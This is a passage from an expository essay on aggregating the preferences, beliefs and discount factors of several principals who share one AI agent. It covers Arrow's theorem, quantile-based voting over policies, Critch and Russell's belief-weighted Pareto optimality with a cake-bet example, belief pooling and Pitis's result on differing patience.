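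1. It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
3. If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the group always shares.
5. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.

If there are more than two options, no method satisfies all five.

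Brandl and Brandt (2017) explain in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* that Arrow's theorem still applies to policies when principals maximise expected utility, if there are at least four basic options. It applies even though these principals can't rank lotteries in just any order. Someone who prefers both P and R to S, for example, must also prefer every lottery between P and R to S. Brandl and Brandt also prove that a method can treat these principals equally and satisfy Arrow's other conditions only if each of them sorts the basic options into two classes, such as good and bad. The method is then approval voting, which selects the option that the most people call good.

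Most voting rules violate the fifth condition. The Borda count, for instance, gives an option one point for every option it beats in each person's ranking. Among Ana and Ben's five plans, Q gets 5 points, P, R and T get 4 each, and S gets 3. If Ben moved Q from third place to last, T would overtake Q, even though neither Ana nor Ben had changed their mind about whether Q is better than T.

### Measuring rank by volume

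Nobody can rank trillions of policies one by one. Alamdari and colleagues measure volumes instead:

1. Describe each policy by its occupancy table. The achievable tables form a convex polytope, $\mathcal O$.
2. For principal $i$ and policy $\pi$, find all the tables that give $i$ a return no higher than $\pi$ does. Returns are linear in the table, so these tables lie on one side of a flat cut through the polytope.
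3. Divide the volume on that side by the total volume:

$$F_i(\pi)=\frac{\mathrm{vol}\{x\in\mathcal O:\ r_i\cdot x\le J_i(\pi)\}}{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal O)}$$

A policy with a rank of 0.8 for a principal is at least as good for that principal as 80% of all policies. Doubling the principal's rewards, or adding a constant to them, leaves every rank the same.

In the corridor, a policy that sends the robot right on 70% of tries has a rank of 0.7 for a principal who wants the right-hand cell and 0.3 for one who wants the left-hand cell.

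Several voting rules follow from this definition. Under α-approval, each principal approves the policies they give a rank of at least α, and the policy with the most approvals wins. The Borda count picks the policy with the highest total rank. Max-quantile picks the policy whose lowest rank from any principal is highest. It builds on quantile fairness, under which a policy is $q$-quantile fair if every principal gives it a rank of at least $q$.

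The proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981, protects groups by excluding every option that a group can block. In the version for policies, 60% of the principals can block a policy if they all prefer the same 40% of policies, plus a small margin, over that policy. Moulin proved that the core is never empty for a finite list of options, and it is never empty in the version for policies either.

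Suppose nine principals want the right-hand cell and one wants the left. The rules give very different answers:

| Rule | Share of tries to the right | Rank for each of the nine | Rank for the one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% approval | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more | 0.2 or less |
| Borda | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Proportional veto core | about 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Max-quantile | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Max-quantile depends only on the lowest rank, so nine people who agree have no more influence than one. This would be hard to defend to a team of ten, but it stops a firm from gaining influence by registering nine employees as principals. The veto core gives each side influence in proportion to its numbers, which seems the better default when the principals are individual people.

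Each rule violates at least one of Arrow's conditions. Approval, Borda and max-quantile all violate the fifth condition, because a policy's rank depends on all the other policies. Approval also violates the third, because two policies that everyone approves of tie even if everyone prefers one of them. The veto core doesn't rank policies. It only separates policies that some group can block from those that no group can.

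If lotteries are allowed, the polytope for Ana and Ben is the set of all lotteries over their five plans. Max-quantile selects a lottery that gives Q with a probability of about 0.9 and R otherwise. This lottery is worth 6.48 to Ana and 6.31 to Ben, and it has a rank of 0.79 for both. Borda selects a similar lottery, worth 6.75 to Ana and 6.15 to Ben. The veto core contains every Pareto-optimal lottery that both of them rank above at least half of the others, so Ana's value can range from 5.54 to 7.32.

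To find a policy in the core, Alamdari and colleagues have the principals take turns removing their least favourite part of what remains. With $n$ principals, each can remove up to almost $1/n$ of the original volume. The order can matter a lot. If Ana goes first, she removes her worst half of the lotteries, and Ben then removes nearly everything except his favourites among the rest. Ana ends up with about 5.54 and Ben with about 6.88. If Ben goes first, Ana gets about 7.32 and Ben about 5.46. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026), a paper on elections, notes that a rule called SimultaneousVeto also selects from the core. It deals with finite lists of candidates, but a version for policies could remove the advantage of going last.

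### A minimum rank for everyone

Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy has a rank of at least $1/e$, or about 36.8%, for every principal, however many principals there are and whatever they want. Their policy is the centroid of the polytope, the average of all achievable tables. The mathematician Branko Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex body leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side. For each principal, the policies that are no better than the centroid lie on one side of such a cut, so they make up at least $1/e$ of the polytope's volume.

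The guarantee is slightly higher when the polytope has few dimensions. With $d$ dimensions it is $(d/(d+1))^d$, which is 41% for Ana and Ben's lotteries.

No higher guarantee is possible in general. Suppose the agent makes one choice among $\ell$ actions, and each of $\ell$ principals wants to avoid a different one. Whatever lottery the agent uses, at least one principal faces a probability of $1/\ell$ or more of getting the action they want to avoid. The policy's rank for that principal is at most $(1-1/\ell)^{\ell-1}$, which approaches $1/e$ as $\ell$ grows. Alamdari and colleagues' example, in which each principal wants a different action, doesn't prove this limit, because an even lottery then has a rank of about 63% for everyone when $\ell$ is large.

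*Fair Division via Quantile Shares* (2023) introduced quantile fairness for a harder problem, dividing goods that can't be split. It guarantees each of $n$ people a rank of only $1/n$, or $1/(2e)$ if a version of the Erdős matching conjecture, a statement about families of sets, is true. It also shows that no general guarantee can exceed $1/e$. Alamdari and colleagues described their $1/e$ guarantee for policies as twice as good, but Jain, Mizgerd and Ravichandran have since shown in *Thinned Quantile Shares are Universally Feasible* (2026) that the same conjecture implies $1/e$ for goods too. The result for policies still needs no conjecture, because an agent can mix policies.

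The centroid is rarely a good choice because it does not depend on what the principals want. For Ana and Ben, it is an even lottery over all five plans, worth (5.6, 5.4), and Q dominates it. Max-quantile therefore searches for the highest guarantee available. It tries a value of $q$, calculates the return each principal needs for a rank of $q$, and uses linear programming to check whether any policy gives every principal at least that return. It then tries a higher $q$ if such a policy exists and a lower one if not.

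Several policies may meet the final minimums, and one of them may dominate another. Alamdari and colleagues choose the one with the highest sum of returns. Any policy that dominated it would also meet the minimums and have a higher sum, so the chosen policy is Pareto optimal. The same step works for the other rules. But summing returns brings back the problem of units unless the designer first scales each principal's returns from 0 to 1.

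### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspector who watches five warehouses. Each warehouse is in one of three stages (normal, risky or incident), which gives $3^5=243$ states. At each step the inspector can do nothing or visit one warehouse, which returns it to normal for a small penalty. An unvisited warehouse moves one stage closer to an incident with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. Principals lose reward when a warehouse they care about has an incident.

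In one version, five principals each care about a different warehouse. In the other, ten principals each care about a random set of warehouses. The results below are averages over ten random problems, after scaling each principal's return from 0 to 1. A lower Gini index means more equal returns. The Nash score is the geometric mean of the returns, so higher is better. The egalitarian rule maximises the lowest unscaled return, then the second lowest, and so on. The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the unscaled returns.

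| Rule | Gini, five principals | Nash, five principals | Gini, ten principals | Nash, ten principals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| 90% approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| 80% approval | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |

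The voting rules gave far more equal results than the other two. Max-quantile's results were clearly more equal than Borda's only with ten principals, where its Nash score was slightly lower. Plurality counts only the principals who get their best policy, so it left out almost everyone.

The design of the test favoured the voting rules. The program multiplied each principal's penalties by a random number between 0.25 and the number of principals, so with ten principals, one person's penalties could arbitrarily be forty times another's. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules used the scaled penalties, but the final scoring removed the scaling. If the larger penalties had reflected greater harm, the utilitarian rule would have been right to give them more weight. The experiment also left out other rules unaffected by scale, such as the Nash product or a sum of returns scaled from 0 to 1. It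 shows that meaningless units can do serious damage, but not that voting is the best way to avoid it.

### Counting policies

A rank of 0.8 depends on how we count policies. Suppose an agent can stop or continue, and if it continues, it chooses between two tasks. For a principal who wants it to stop, a policy that stops half the time beats 75% of policies if we draw tables uniformly from the polytope, but only 50% if we draw the probability of each action uniformly. Continuing takes up more of the polytope's volume because there is more to do afterwards, and this makes this principal look better served.

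Jain and colleagues also had to choose a benchmark. They compare each person's share of indivisible goods with a smaller random bundle, in which each good appears less often than an even lottery would allow. This lets them prove a guarantee without relying on a conjecture. A designer who promises principals a minimum rank should tell them what that rank is measured against.

Some voting rules are also sensitive to redundant options. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives the example of a group choosing between a Chinese restaurant and an Indian one. Under these rules, especially the Borda count, adding a second, very similar Chinese restaurant can change the outcome. Such rules fail a standard called independence of clones, which *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) describes. Under that standard, adding a duplicate can change the winner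 only from one duplicate to another.

If an engineer gives Ana and Ben's assistant a second way of carrying out R, with the same results, more of the polytope lies near Ben's favourite plan. Ben's rank for Q falls from 0.69 to 0.47, and Ana's rises from 0.89 to 0.96. The max-quantile choice therefore shifts in Ben's favour, from (6.48, 6.31) to about (5.70, 6.78), although the assistant can't do anything new. By contrast, adding the plan worth −4 to Ana and 1 to Ben would lower Ana's utility by only about 0.1 under max-quantile, compared with 5 units when we scaled utilities from 0 to 1.

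One repair is to give near-duplicates less weight. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a weighted method for training reward models that is robust to near-duplicates. For a shared agent, the designer could also measure volume in the set of achievable utilities instead of the set of tables. A second version of R would then have no effect, because it adds no new pair of utilities. The $1/e$ guarantee would still hold, because the set of achievable utilities is convex too. But each principal's rank would depend on what the other principals want, which may be harder to explain.

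Voting by rank also ignores how much each person has at stake. If the robot going right would ruin one principal and going left would mildly annoy another, their rankings are the same as if both cared equally. As a compromise, principals could grade policies with words such as "good" or "terrible". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, choosing the option with the highest median grade satisfies versions of all five of Arrow's conditions. But if people can use very different standards for each grade, the grades contain no more information than rankings, and a similar impossibility result applies. Ranks seem most suitable when the designer has no reason to think the stakes differ greatly.

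Some of the rules are also hard to compute. Finding the plurality winner requires finding the largest group of principals who can all have their best policy at once. This is at least as hard as finding the largest group of people in a network with no two connected, a problem with no known fast solution, even an approximate one. Approval is hard to compute for α above 7/8, but easy below $1/e$, where some policy satisfies everyone. Alamdari and colleagues leave open how hard the Borda count is to compute. For finite lists, *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) gives a fast algorithm for finding the core.

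In the warehouse problem, sampling 500,000 random policies to estimate the ranks took up to two hours, and each rule then ran in under ten minutes. Alamdari and colleagues expect to need better algorithms for problems with more than thousands of principals, states or actions. An assistant that works in text has far more possible histories than that, so its principals would probably have to vote on a short list of candidate policies. Whoever drew up the list could influence the result.

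## When principals hold different beliefs

So far, the principals have disagreed only about what they want, but they may also disagree about what will happen. For example, Ana may expect a plan to give her 7 while Ben is sure it will give her only 3. When each principal judges policies by their own probabilities, a Pareto-optimal agent behaves quite differently than it would if they shared the same beliefs.

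### A bet about a cake

Critch and Russell use the example of a robot that belongs to Alice and Bob. The robot is about to see a cake, and it can give the whole cake to Alice, give it all to Bob or split it equally between them. Each of them values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each knows what the other thinks.

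If the robot always halves the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, which is in effect a bet between them on the colour. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, and so does Bob. Both prefer it to halving, so halving is a dominated policy.

A robot that looks at the cake and then applies fixed weights can't carry out this bet, because no choice of weights gives both Alice and Bob an expected utility of 27. Let $r$ be the weight on Alice's utility and $1-r$ the weight on Bob's. Halving the cake scores 20, giving Alice everything scores $30r$, and giving Bob everything scores $30(1-r)$. If $r$ is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot halves the cake whatever colour it sees. At exactly 1/3, halving ties with giving Bob everything, so the robot could let the colour break the tie, but Alice would never get more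 than half and so could not expect more than 20. At exactly 2/3, Bob could not expect more than 20 for the same reason.

Fixed weights do work if the designer applies them to whole policies before the robot has seen anything. With equal weights, Alice's and Bob's expectations each contribute 13.5 to the bet's score, for a total of 27, while halving the cake scores 20. It is harder to work out what those initial weights imply once the robot sees a red cake.

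### How the weights move

Critch and Russell's general theorem answers this for any number of steps and observations. Its proof combines four facts:

1. The geometric argument for weighted sums still works when the principals use different probabilities, because randomising among policies still averages each principal's expected utility. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, with some weights $w_j$. Each expectation, written $\mathbb E_j$, comes from principal $j$'s own model of the world.
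2. This sum is also the policy's expected utility in the combined problem from the first section, where a hidden coin picks principal $j$, with probability $w_j$, and that principal's model and utility then apply.
3. By Bellman's principle of optimality, the best policy for a single problem takes the best action after each history, given how it will act later. What it would have done after some other history makes no difference.
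4. The agent never sees the coin, but its observations are evidence about how the coin landed. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it picked principal $j$ is proportional to $w_j$ times the probability that $j$'s model gave to those observations.

After a history $h_i$, the agent should therefore choose the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_j w_j\,\mathbb P_j\big(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i})\big)\,\mathbb E_j[U_j\mid h_i,a]$$

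The middle term is the probability that principal $j$ assigned to everything the agent has observed. The "do" means this probability treats the agent's past actions as given, so a principal gains weight by predicting what the agent sees, not what it does. If the principals have the same beliefs, the middle terms are equal and cancel out, leaving the fixed weights of Harsanyi's theorem.

If the initial weights are equal, a red cake changes them to 0.5 × 0.9 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 for Bob. Alice then has 0.9 of the total weight, which is above 2/3, so she gets the whole cake. Any initial weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11 leads to the same bet. If the initial weights were equal but each person were only 60% sure of their colour, the new weights would be in a ratio of 1.5 to one and the robot would halve the cake. Both would prefer this, since the bet would be worth only 18 to each.

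The weights can change very quickly. Suppose the agent receives a series of independent signals, and Alice and Bob disagree about each one as they do about the cake. Every red signal multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by nine, and every green one divides it by nine. From equal weights, Alice has 90% of the total after one red signal, 98.8% after two and 99.9% after three. Even if Bob had negotiated her down to an initial weight of 1%, three red signals would raise it to 88%. The principals' forecasts can therefore matter more than the initial weights they negotiate.

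Small disagreements also add up. If Alice thinks that 55% of signals will be red, Bob thinks 45%, and 275 of the first 500 are red, Alice's odds rise about 23,000-fold. An agent that runs for years will probably end up almost entirely serving whichever principal had the slightly better model.

Under this rule, a principal who correctly predicts which colour is more common can still lose odds by being overconfident. Suppose Alice expects 90% of signals to be red, Bob expects 50%, and the true figure is 70%. Seven red signals and three green ones multiply Alice's odds by $1.8^7\times0.2^3$, which is about 0.49, so she loses about half her odds.

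It makes sense for the agent to rely more on Alice's forecasts when they turn out to be better. Critch acknowledges that giving more weight to her wishes as well is less intuitive. The hidden coin links a fact about the world to a claim about whose utility the agent ought to pursue, which many people would call a category mistake. But the principals don't have to believe in any such link. They accept the shift because each expects to benefit from it. By her own probabilities, Alice expects the first cake to raise her share of the weight from 0.5 to 0.82 on average, and Bob expects the same for his.

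### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues call this approach negotiable reinforcement learning. They tested it in a modified version of FrozenLake, a small grid world in which an agent moves north, south, east or west towards a goal. Each principal had its own goal. Principal 1 believed every move would succeed, while Principal 2 believed the ice was slippery, so that each move had a 20% chance of taking the agent to the wrong neighbouring square.

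The best action depended on the agent's location and each principal's current weight. Desai and colleagues computed a policy with point-based value iteration, a standard method that solves the problem for a sample of 331 possible beliefs in this case. They then ran the policy in each of the two worlds.

In the world without slipping, the agent first headed for principal 2's goal in the top right corner. Each successful move raised principal 1's odds by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25. By frame 9, eight successful moves had raised the odds about sixfold, and the agent turned down towards principal 1's goal. In the slippery world, the first move went wrong. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so principal 1's weight fell to zero at once and the agent went to principal 2's goal.

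Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing principal would expect at each point on the agent's path. From each point, they ran 100 simulations in the world that principal believed in and averaged the rewards. In the run without slipping, principal 2's forecast stayed high until frame 9 and then fell sharply. In the slippery run, principal 1's forecast collapsed after the first move.

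The experiment shows that an agent can learn the behaviour the theorem requires, at least in a very small world with two possible models. It doesn't show how real principals would react. The forecasts suggest that trouble would start when the agent changes course, because the loser may see no sign of it before then.

### Holding the loser to the bargain

Once the robot has seen a red cake, Bob expects nothing, although he could have had half. He would like to renegotiate, but Alice has no reason to agree. Critch and Russell therefore argue for such contracts only if the principals will still be willing to honour them after the bets are settled. Desai and colleagues likewise warn that the losing party may be tempted to stop cooperating.

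Bob at least has to admit that the cake is red, but principal 2 on the frozen lake may not think anything has been settled. If each move has an 80% chance of success, eight in a row will succeed about 17% of the time, so principal 2 can reasonably attribute the result to luck and regard the agent's turn as a mistake.

A couple sharing a robot may argue over this, but it is more serious for the two nations in Critch's original example. The nation that loses the bet has a strong reason to build its own system, which the shared system was supposed to prevent.

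One remedy is to limit the bet so that the loser never gains by leaving. Suppose either Alice or Bob could walk away after seeing the cake and get something worth 8. When the cake is red, the robot could halve it with probability 0.4 and otherwise give it all to Alice. Bob then gets 8 on average and Alice gets 26. If the robot does the reverse for a green cake, each of them initially expects 0.9 × 26 + 0.1 × 8 = 24.2. That is less than the 27 from the full bet but more than the 20 from always halving. If walking away were worth 20, no bet would be possible. The designer of a shared agent therefore needs to know what each principal could get by leaving at every stage, as well as at the start.

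### Agreeing for opposite reasons

A deeper objection is that Alice and Bob's agreement isn't a good reason to accept the bet. They both like the policy only because at least one of them is wrong about the cake. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) calls this spurious unanimity. *Philippe Mongin 1950–2020* (Fleurbaey, 2020) gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

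Mongin's own example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want its old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to bring in enough foreign goods and people to make that happen. The rest love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, and an international organisation would pay for it, but Mongin argues that the organisation should not treat this unanimity as a reason to build.

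He argues that a preference alone isn't a reason for anyone else to act. An outside observer has to look at people's reasons for their preferences, and here those reasons contradict each other. The observer could still decide in favour of the bridge, but only by siding with one group, and the Pareto principle gives no guidance on which group to choose.

Principals with different beliefs and conflicting goals often agree on a choice for opposite reasons. Mongin shows that, in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, if two people rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways and their probabilities differ at all, they agree for opposite reasons on infinitely many pairs of options. An agent that searches a large space of policies for Pareto improvements is likely to find many such pairs.

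Mongin also extends the objection to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor better off. Cynics want only the first effect, sentimentalists want only the second, and each group puts up with the other effect to get the one it wants. Mongin thinks their agreement is spurious too. The objection seems too strong here when applied to a shared agent, because nobody is mistaken and principals who accept the same compromise usually do so for different reasons.

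### A test for bets

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) limits the objection to cases where beliefs differ. It compares two mathematically identical trades. In one, Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, so they swap fruit. In the other, Ann thinks the price of oil will probably be above $100 in a year and Bill thinks it probably won't, so they each bet a dollar. Both trades are Pareto improvements, but tastes can't be mistaken, whereas Ann and Bill's beliefs are incompatible.

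They don't want to rule out every trade between people with different beliefs. In their third example, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry puts the chance at 30%, but he doesn't mind risk and will invest the $1 million for half of the profit. At 30%, his expected gain is 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. The deal moves risk to the person who minds it less, and it doesn't depend on their disagreement, because both would still want it if Barry agreed with Agnes's estimate.

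Under their definition, one option no-betting-Pareto dominates another if it passes two tests:

1. Everyone whom the change affects prefers it, given their actual beliefs.
2. There is some single set of probabilities under which they would all still prefer it.

The cake bet passes the first test but fails the second. Let $p$ be the probability of a red cake. Alice prefers the bet to halving the cake only if $30p>20$, which requires $p>2/3$. Bob prefers it only if $30(1-p)>20$, which requires $p<1/3$. No value of $p$ satisfies both conditions.

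Gilboa and colleagues prove that the second test is equivalent to one that doesn't use probabilities. For every weighted average of the affected people's utilities, there must be at least one state of the world in which the change raises that average. The cake bet fails this test too. With equal weights, it gives an average of 15 whether the cake is red or green, while halving the cake gives 20. The winner gains 10 and the loser loses 20, and the bet looks good to both only because their forecasts conflict.

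The second test needs only the principals' utilities, so a designer can run it without asking anyone about their beliefs, which removes one opportunity to misreport. The test is deliberately weak, since Gilboa and colleagues accept any shared probability, even one far from what any of the people involved believes. Other economists have proposed that the shared probability should lie between the people's actual beliefs, or that everyone should gain under every person's beliefs. The reply to the first proposal is that if each person may be wrong, they may all be wrong in the same direction.

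A bet that fails the test is still Pareto-optimal, but so is halving, because neither dominates the other. The designer has to choose between them on other grounds.

The test also depends on Gilboa and colleagues' view that beliefs about, say, inflation can be mistaken even though nobody can measure the right probability. If everyone could measure probabilities objectively, the principals would never disagree for long and the test would be pointless. A difference in beliefs would be no more suspicious than a difference in tastes if probabilities were only a mathematical device for describing someone's choices. Gilboa and Samuelson point out in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the definition may also be too strict for people who don't have precise probabilities.

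### Why no group belief satisfies everyone

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that a designer can't guarantee Pareto-optimal results by giving the agent one set of beliefs and one set of values, each a fair combination of the principals' own. In their setting, the group's beliefs depend only on individual beliefs, its values depend only on individual values, and it must adopt any belief that everyone shares. The only Pareto-optimal methods that meet these requirements copy one person's beliefs and ignore everyone else's.

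Mongin proved a related theorem in 1995 about a group whose members all maximise expected utility using their own probabilities, and an observer who does the same on the group's behalf. If the observer must prefer whatever everyone strictly prefers, the observer has to share one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. Under the strong Pareto condition, no such observer exists. The theorem requires some technical conditions, and Brandl notes that the problem goes away if the members all have the same beliefs or all have the same utilities.

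The cake example shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose the robot gives Alice's and Bob's utilities equal weight and adopts a single probability $p$ for red. Whatever $p$ is, the bet is worth $\tfrac12\times30p+\tfrac12\times30(1-p)=15$ and halving is worth 20. The robot therefore halves the cake, although both owners prefer the bet. It would accept the bet if it adopted Alice's belief and gave her utility nearly all the weight, but that would be close to a dictatorship.

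Critch and Russell's agent avoids the theorems because it never separates beliefs from values. It judges what is good for Alice using Alice's probabilities, and what is good for Bob using Bob's. The drawback is that it makes every bet that suits both. A designer who doesn't want this has to give up the Pareto condition in some cases where beliefs differ.

### Sharing information and pooling beliefs

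Before compromising, the principals should tell each other what they know. Mongin gives an example where this matters. Two people each draw a ball from an urn in which one ball in ten is white, look at it and put it back. Each then estimates the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even, meaning zero or two. Someone who drew a white ball will say 10%, because the number is even only if the other person's ball is also white. If both say 10%, both must have drawn white balls, so the number is certainly even. Their unanimous answer is therefore wrong, and averaging their answers would also give 10%. If they hear each other's answers, they can make the same inference and correct themselves.

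Robert Aumann generalized this point in a theorem published in 1976. If two people start with the same probabilities and their current probabilities are common knowledge, their current probabilities must be equal. Such people would stop betting against each other once they had discussed their beliefs for long enough. Critch and Russell assume that the principals have already had this discussion and still disagree, and they leave the question of how to reach that point to later work.

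Principals may not want to share what they know without getting something in return. Critch suggests that Alice could accept a lower weight in exchange for Bob's information, since better information would help her get more out of the agent. He also considers asking each principal how their beliefs would change in response to the other's, and then looking for a pair of beliefs that neither would revise further. There may be several such pairs, and the method provides no way to choose among them.

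If the principals still disagree, the designer can combine their beliefs. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) justifies this by applying the Pareto condition only where beliefs agree. In its example, two gentlemen consider a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and death at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so both want to fight. But their average utility is −2 whoever wins, so no shared belief would make the duel worthwhile for the pair.

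They therefore require only that the group be indifferent between two options when every member is indifferent and all members agree on how likely each outcome is. This condition holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs, but it doesn't determine the weights. Brandl adds further axioms, including equal treatment, which lead to a simple average of the members' beliefs and a sum of their utilities, each scaled from 0 to 1 and given equal weight. In the cake example, this gives a 50% chance of red, and the robot halves the cake.

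Averaging has a serious flaw for an agent that keeps learning. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows this with a variation on the duel. There are now three possibilities: the first gentleman is stronger, the second is stronger, or the second has a better weapon and would win. The first gentleman assigns these probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and the second assigns them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. The second gentleman doesn't mind dying, so he values death at 0. Then both learn that the second does not have a better weapon.

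The group can combine the two men's beliefs after each man has updated on the news, or combine their old beliefs and then update the result. The table shows the group's expected utility from a duel, with equal weights throughout. Not fighting has a utility of 0.

| Way of combining beliefs | Before the news | After: update, then combine | After: combine, then update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | −0.75 | −0.19 | +0.08 |
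| Geometric pooling | −0.74 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

If the group averages its members' probabilities, whether the men fight depends on whether it averages before or after updating on the evidence. Geometric pooling gives the same answer in either order. It multiplies the two probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to 1. Dietrich proves that a group must add utilities and pool beliefs geometrically if it is to maximise expected utility, update by Bayes' rule and respect unanimity at least when its members agree on all probabilities. The proof also assumes that the group's preferences change continuously with those of its members, and it doesn't cover the case of exactly two possible states.

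Dietrich's weaker Pareto condition also addresses the problem that people can agree on a probability for different reasons. Ana and Ben might both think a project has a 60% chance of being late, Ana because she expects a supplier to fail and Ben because he expects a strike. Under the 2004 condition, this would count as real agreement, while Dietrich's condition applies only if Ana and Ben also agree about the supplier and the strike.

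But with geometric pooling, if one principal gives something a probability of zero, the pooled probability is zero too, whatever the others believe. On the frozen lake, the pooled belief would be that the agent can't slip, which would leave no way to account for the first slip. A designer who uses this method should probably not accept probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

The agent could also ignore the principals' beliefs and use its own forecasts. This is close to what Mongin calls the ex post school, whose members apply the Pareto principle only to outcomes and let the observer supply the probabilities. Mongin complains that the school never explains where the observer's probabilities should come from. An agent with a good track record would be a suitable source, if the principals trusted it. Even then, the agent should consider the principals' beliefs, because they may reveal things it hasn't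 seen, as the urn example shows.

### Bets that the principals choose

Alice and Bob could object to all of these alternatives. They own the cake and understand the bet, and a robot that halves the cake to protect them from each other's forecasts gives each of them 7 less than they expected. If shared agents regularly overruled their owners like this, people would have less reason to share them, which was Critch and Russell's main argument for Pareto optimality.

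Mongin separates the Pareto principle from the principle that people's unanimous decisions should be carried out, and he thinks that spurious unanimity is probably not enough to overturn the second. If Alice and Bob knowingly agree to bet, the robot can carry out the bet because they decided on it, whether or not it makes both of them better off.

That defence doesn't cover bets that nobody chose. A designer who builds an agent to be Pareto optimal under each principal's own beliefs commits the principals to a bet on every observation that their models predict differently, and they may not realise this until one of them has lost most of their influence. Critch and Russell suggest that making these bets explicit could lead to contracts that both sides like better. It would also let the principals refuse some of the bets. A sensible default would be to share information, pool the beliefs that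 still differ and keep the weights on the principals' utilities fixed, except for bets that the principals have asked for and that the loser would be able to honour.

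## When principals differ in patience

Principals who expect the same things to happen may still disagree about how much the future matters. The more patient a principal is, the closer its discount factor is to 1. Such differences are common. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) cites an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect to live about 50% longer than he can, which gives her more reason to care about their savings.

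Jackson and Yariv also show that adding up such preferences can make a group's choices inconsistent over time. Two people with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 share everything they receive. They can have 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow. The discounted totals are 20 for today and 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 for tomorrow, so the pair takes the 10. If both options come a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, and the pair prefers to wait for the 15. Each person is consistent, since the impatient one prefers the earlier reward in both cases and the patient one prefers the later reward in both.

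No single discount factor can produce this pattern. A unit of utility for each person is worth 2 to the pair if it arrives today, 1.3 if it arrives tomorrow and 0.89 if it arrives the day after. The first day's delay multiplies the value by 0.65 and the second by about 0.68, and the multiplier keeps rising towards 0.8, the patient person's factor. *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2005) proves a similar result for groups that divide an income efficiently. Under a standard assumption about attitudes to risk, the group discounts the distant future at a lower rate than the near future, even if each member's rate is constant.

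### Pitis's impossibility result

Pitis asks whether any reasonable way of combining such preferences could give the agent an ordinary reward function, which depends only on the current state and action. The group's ranking has to meet four conditions:

1. It satisfies the expected-utility axioms.
2. It is dynamically consistent, meaning that what the group wants today for tomorrow is what it will want when tomorrow comes.
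3. It satisfies Pareto indifference.
4. The method works for any combination of individual preferences, and each person's preferences can affect the result.

The individuals' own rankings satisfy the first two conditions. Pitis proves that no group ranking can satisfy all four if it ignores the past.

The proof calculates in two ways how a change to the agent's plan for tomorrow affects the group's value today. The first two conditions imply that a policy's value today is today's reward plus a discount factor times the policy's value tomorrow. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group's value is a weighted sum of the individual values, with the same weights in every state. If we discount each principal's gain from the change and then take the weighted sum, principal $i$'s gain is multiplied by $w_i\gamma_i$. If we take the weighted sum first and then apply the group's discount factor, it is multiplied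 by $w_i\gamma_G$. The two must be equal for every principal, and no weight is zero, so every principal must have the group's discount factor.

Pitis solves this by letting the weights depend on the past. At each step, the agent multiplies each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor. The combined reward is then non-Markovian, because the same action in the same state can earn different rewards at different times. The agent doesn't need to remember its full history, only one extra number per principal, or just the time step if the discount factors are constant. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, likewise show that adding the time step to the state turns the problem into a standard one.

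### When to expand the hotel

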